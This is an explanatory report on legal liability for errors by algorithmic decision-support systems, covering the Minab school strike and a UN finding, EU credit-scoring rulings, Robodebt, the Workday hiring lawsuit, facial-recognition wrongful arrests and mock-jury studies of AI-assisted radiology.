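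Bo says that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, so failing to configure them properly would breach the duty of precaution. But some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records, which it did not do, and Palantir added further checks only after the strike. An investigator would need to establish what the software could do on 28 February. The case against the deployer would be stronger if the function existed and somebody left it off, but if it did not exist, staff should have checked the records another way.

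### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime in Minab. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* quotes its finding that the US launched "an indiscriminate attack" and violated the principles of distinction and precaution. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes its finding that the failure to update the databases and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that the US had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It made a similar war-crime finding about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

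"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the mission had interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images, videos and 75 documents from Iran's government, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Those figures are for the whole report, which also finds that Iran committed crimes against humanity against its own people. The mission could not enter Iran, and the US did not answer its requests for information.

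The finding of recklessness is the most contestable part. The mission noted that missiles hit the school more than once, which is good evidence that someone aimed at the building but not that they knew it was a school. It also cited statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth that dismissed limits on the use of force. These may show a general attitude, but not what the officers who approved this target knew. The reported warnings in the targeting databases would be much better evidence if documents confirmed that somebody saw one attached to this site.

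It is also open to question whether "indiscriminate attack" is the right name for the crime. An attack can count as indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and a school is not one. But the planners apparently believed they were aiming at a specific naval building, so a defence lawyer would call the strike mistaken rather than indiscriminate. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

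The US government rejected the report. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*. His claim, even if true, would rebut an accusation of deliberate attack but not one of recklessness.

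The UN mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Yeni Safak's *UN mission finds 'reasonable grounds' for US war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission called for full reparations and urged other states to use universal jurisdiction, which lets a country's courts try certain serious crimes wherever they happened. Neither the US nor Iran belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but that would also expose its own officials to prosecution. An Iranian vice president has said Tehran has begun proceedings in the US and four European countries, according to *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran. State immunity will probably be a serious obstacle to any claim against the US government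 itself.

### Policy on decision support, and the suppliers

Pentagon policy puts its most specific safeguards on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that these weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets special testing and review requirements. It does not cover software that only recommends a target. The law of war still applies to anyone who uses such software, but commanders have no equivalent directive specifying how much testing the software needs or how much time is needed to review its recommendations. The 2022 programme to reduce civilian deaths partly filled this gap until the administration dismantled most of the programme.

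The 2026 proposals in Congress would extend the directive to targeting software and create a repository of AI failures. They could prevent some errors and preserve evidence of others, but they would not settle whether recklessness is a crime or give victims a right to payment. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the Minab strike as a possible war crime. Scharf and Bazzy observe that expert groups at the UN have concentrated on banning fully autonomous weapons. A treaty limited to those weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike, because people approved it.

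Suppliers are unlikely to face criminal liability under present law. The ICC can try people but not companies. To convict a supplier's employee of assisting a war crime, its prosecutors must normally show that the employee acted in order to help the crime, although some other tribunals have required only knowledge. An engineer who failed to warn an army about old records would be unlikely to meet either test without knowing that a crime was probable. Scharf and Bazzy's wider category of commanders could include that engineer, but this would be fairest where the supplier kept real control, for example by running the software inside a military headquarters and deciding which warnings users saw. Civil claims over a defective product follow different rules, and in the US, military contractors have special defences against them.

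## Liability in policing, welfare, hiring and medicine

Civilian courts and inquiries have examined wrong recommendations much more closely than military ones. The civilian cases concern credit scores, welfare debts, job applications and arrests, and researchers have used mock juries to study missed diagnoses. The legal rules differ, but the outcome often depends on how closely someone followed the system's output and who held the evidence of what went wrong.

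### When is a recommendation itself a decision?

A supplier can argue that it only gave advice and somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit information company, took this position after a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

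The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant before anyone at the bank looked at the file.

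The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. When the rule applies, it forbids the automated decision unless a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. There must also be safeguards, such as a way to have a human reconsider the result. The Court did not ban credit scores or find that OQ's score was wrong.

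The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. A bank that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores is probably drawing strongly on the score, and one that refuses 600 may not be. But the rate alone can mislead, because a careful clerk who reads every file might also refuse 980 if the score is usually right. A better test would be whether the clerk still follows the score when a payslip or bank statement contradicts it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so the ruling may not extend to a system whose users often overrule it.

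A later case concerned what a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. According to the judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, the score Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed to her indicated very good credit. It also told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the contradiction.

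The Court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary, explains that handing over an algorithm is not enough, but that saying how different data would have changed the result could help. For example, the company might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. If she had in fact lived there that long, she would know which record to correct, but not whether length of residence is a good predictor of who pays their bills.

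A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the claimant may see. This helps claimants, but it can take years. CK won her case in an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

### Who answers for a false assumption?

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule rather than machine learning. Welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. From 2015 the government compared those reports with tax office records, which often gave only a total for the year. If the totals did not match and the person could not explain the difference, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

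Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system treated them as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose the full benefit was A$550 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Each fortnight on benefits | True earnings | Averaged earnings |
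|---|---:|---:|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit for those earnings | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850. Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but people who need benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have one. The debt would be false even if the arithmetic and the tax record were correct.

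The government also made people disprove the debts, which meant finding payslips that could be several years old, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an Australian member of parliament, describes people who spent years trying to prove they owed nothing. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), the government's payments agency took A$11,500 from one woman's bank account without warning.

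This arrangement could hide the scheme's errors from the agency. If the agency raised 1,000 false debts and only 200 people could find their payslips, it would cancel those 200 debts and record the other 800 as money owed. The scheme would look 80% accurate even though every debt was false.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. The government conceded the point in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* notes that the scheme was linked to suicides.

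By the time a judge approved the first class-action settlement in June 2021, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million, which also had to cover legal costs. Even before those costs, the payment would have averaged less than A$300 per person. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

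The consequences for officials were much milder. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed could face fines or demotion, but the Public Service Commission could not punish those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, partly because it could not impose sanctions (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It later reversed that decision and announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026).

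According to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials from another department who were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015. It also found that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them for criminal charges. It cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who initiated Robodebt and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading.

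Robodebt is strong evidence that responsibility can become blurred without an opaque model. Anyone could have worked through the rule on paper, and lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began. The scheme continued for more than four years despite warnings because the people who could have stopped it received misleading advice or did not press for better advice.

### Can the supplier be liable?

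The main American test case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

Federal law against job discrimination covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. She rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately screen out a protected group, regardless of intent. On the facts alleged, she wrote, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process by recommending some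 candidates" and rejecting others. As in the SCHUFA case, the weight of the recommendation mattered more than who formally made the decision.

One objection to treating Workday as the employers' agent is that an agent normally works under the control of the party that hired it, and employers cannot inspect Workday's models. Chang replies that employers still have enough control, since they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule them or end the contract. Workday's own defence partly supports this. A spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). If that is true, it is easier to call Workday the employers' agent, but harder to show that its software caused the rejections. Evidence of how often recruiters advanced people whom the software ranked low would help settle whether it did.

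The case is still at an early stage, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes that could include millions of people. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group as well. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin plans to hold a hearing in March 2027.

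Lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the plaintiffs say Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that design has a discriminatory effect. Workday answers that the case involves three different features, that customers configure them differently, and that most customers never used one of them.

Workday's argument has some statistical force. Suppose one employer advances 50% of all applicants and another advances 10%, and neither treats older people differently. If 200 older people apply to the first and 800 to the second, 180 of the 1,000 will advance. If 800 younger people apply to the first and 200 to the second, 420 of the 1,000 will advance. The pooled rates would be 18% for older people and 42% for younger people, a disparity that exists at neither employer. But an expert can avoid this mistake by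 comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results, so differences between employers do not make a group case impossible.

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data they need for that comparison. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 order that let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

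A supplier can tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who say the software harmed them. Keeping legal advice confidential may encourage companies to look for problems, but a court could protect the lawyers' analysis and still require a separate test that both sides can see.

Lin also ruled against Workday in June 2026, holding that under California law a supplier can be directly liable for its part in screening even if its customers are not. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether the federal age discrimination law allows applicants to claim disparate impact, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Private claims like this one have become more important because in September 2025 the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations. Such lawsuits are still few,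 and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* think one reason may be that many applicants do not know an employer used AI.

### What the new European rules add

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

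These rules could help a patient whose cancer a faulty program missed. If a doctor missed the cancer too, that would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. When an ordinary error counts as a defect is less clear. If a program finds 90% of cancers, as its supplier accurately stated, a patient whose cancer it misses has suffered from a kind of error that everybody expected. A court would have to decide whether patients were entitled to expect better, perhaps by comparing the program with similar products.

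The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves, so the directive would probably not have helped Mobley, OQ or most people with a false Robodebt bill.

The EU's AI Act instead sets duties in advance and punishes breaches with fines, which do not go to the victim. It classifies many systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police.

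The European Commission's proposal to postpone the Act's logging rules would also postpone these duties. They would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest to systems used in fields such as hiring, credit and policing, and by 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The two laws can reinforce each other, because a product can be presumed defective if the claimant proves that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage.

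### Is the person who relied on the output liable?

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry security image of another man. He spent 30 hours in custody, according to Detroit Metro Times.

The police had a second identification, but it added very little. A security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft in person picked Williams out of a set of photographs. The software had already selected him because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing the photographs with the same video was likely to pick him too. Evidence of where Williams was that day, or what he had bought or sold, would have been a much better check.

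Detroit settled the case for $300,000 in June 2024 (Insurance Journal, *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case*, 2024). The city also agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a photo line-up that directly followed one. Police must also review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they used the technology, and notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence (Fortune, 2024). The review could help people who never sued, including any who pleaded guilty.

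A Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail after a wrongful arrest linked to facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The ACLU of Georgia counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests after face searches in the US. The true number could be higher, because suspects may never learn that police used the software.

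Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, sued three police bodies and individual officers for wrongful arrest in June 2026. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), his lawyers say that he had never been to the city where the crime took place and that police concealed evidence of his innocence when they applied for a warrant. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the face recognition software had given a similarity score of 93%. A similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the match is correct.

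The system ran on software from Idemia, whose newer product made no false matches across a wide range of thresholds in the British tests. The versions and images may have been quite different, but a good laboratory result cannot replace an investigation.

A wrong match alone does not make an American officer liable. The claimant must usually show that police lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to suspect that person. If a judge issued a warrant, the claimant must often show that the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, which is why the alleged concealment is so important to Dillon's case. Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated clearly established law. A city is liable only if its own policies, customs or training caused the violation.

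Settlements leave most of these questions unanswered. The payments to Williams and Reid do not establish how much an officer may rely on a match, and the software suppliers paid neither man.

### How mock juries judge radiologists

The police in those cases trusted a wrong output, but a doctor can also risk liability by rejecting a correct one. Researchers gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often such AI is wrong. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

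| What participants were told | Brain bleed | Chest abnormality |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, with its error rate | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged the same mistake by a radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the problem. When the AI had made the same mistake, this did little to reduce the radiologist's blame unless participants also heard how rarely the AI missed something. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also softened judgments of radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. But in the chest case, the effect of the error rates could have been due to chance.

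A jury has some reason to hold the AI's finding against the radiologist, since it suggests that the problem was visible and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But hindsight can mislead the jury. Suppose that software marks 1,000 scans and only 50 show a real problem. A radiologist who correctly dismisses the 950 false alarms but also dismisses 2 of the real problems has done fairly well. Only those 2 patients are likely to sue, and a jury would hear that the AI was right both times. The radiologist could avoid such lawsuits by ordering more tests for everyone the software marked, but 950 people would then have unnecessary tests.

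*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, varied when the radiologist read the scan. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly decided the scan was normal. About 75% of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with about 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading the scan first also seems to reduce automation bias, so here the legally safer procedure may also be medically better. But a hospital could ask for two readings mainly to protect itself, without giving radiologists enough time to do either properly.

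The participants were members of the public who read short summaries and did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. The results are evidence of how ordinary people react to a disagreement with AI, not a forecast of verdicts. In a real trial, the patient would also have to prove that a competent radiologist would have found the problem and that finding it would have changed the outcome.

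### Who paid, and who had to prove the error

| Case | Who paid or faced a penalty | What the affected person had to show |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet | The rulings awarded no compensation | That the score played a decisive part in the refusal |
| Robodebt | The government paid, and some officials faced disciplinary findings | In practice, that they owed nothing |
| Workday | Nobody so far | That the software screened out a protected group disproportionately |
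| Williams and Reid | A city and a sheriff's office | That police had no reasonable grounds for the arrest |

In every case that led to compensation, the deployer paid. Each deployer was a public body, so the money ultimately came from taxpayers. It makes sense to look to the deployer first, because it chose to use the system and acted on its output. But a supplier that never pays a share has less reason to fix a weakness its customers have not noticed. Few individuals faced serious consequences for their role. The clearest findings against named people were in Robodebt, and they rested on written records of what those people had told others.

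The amount each person received had little to do with the number of people harmed. Williams got $300,000 for an arrest that put him in jail for 30 hours, while the first Robodebt settlement came to less than A$300 per person beyond the refunds. The harms differed, but so did the ways people could claim compensation. A wrongful arrest can justify an individual lawsuit, but a false debt of a few thousand dollars or one lost job application usually cannot. If Workday succeeds in splitting up the group, the plaintiffs could still sue individually, but most probably could not afford to.

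The burden of proof is most harmful when it falls on the person with the fewest records. A welfare agency can ask an employer for old payslips more easily than a former employee can, and a software supplier knows which version produced a score. The imbalance is even greater in war, where a victim's family may be unable to learn whether anyone used software. The new European product rules move part of the burden to the manufacturer without presuming that every error is a defect. A similar rule for public agencies would require them to establish a debt or a suspicion with evidence other than the system's output. Agencies would work more slowly and fail to collect some valid debts, but they could no longer treat a missing payslip as proof that their calculation was right.
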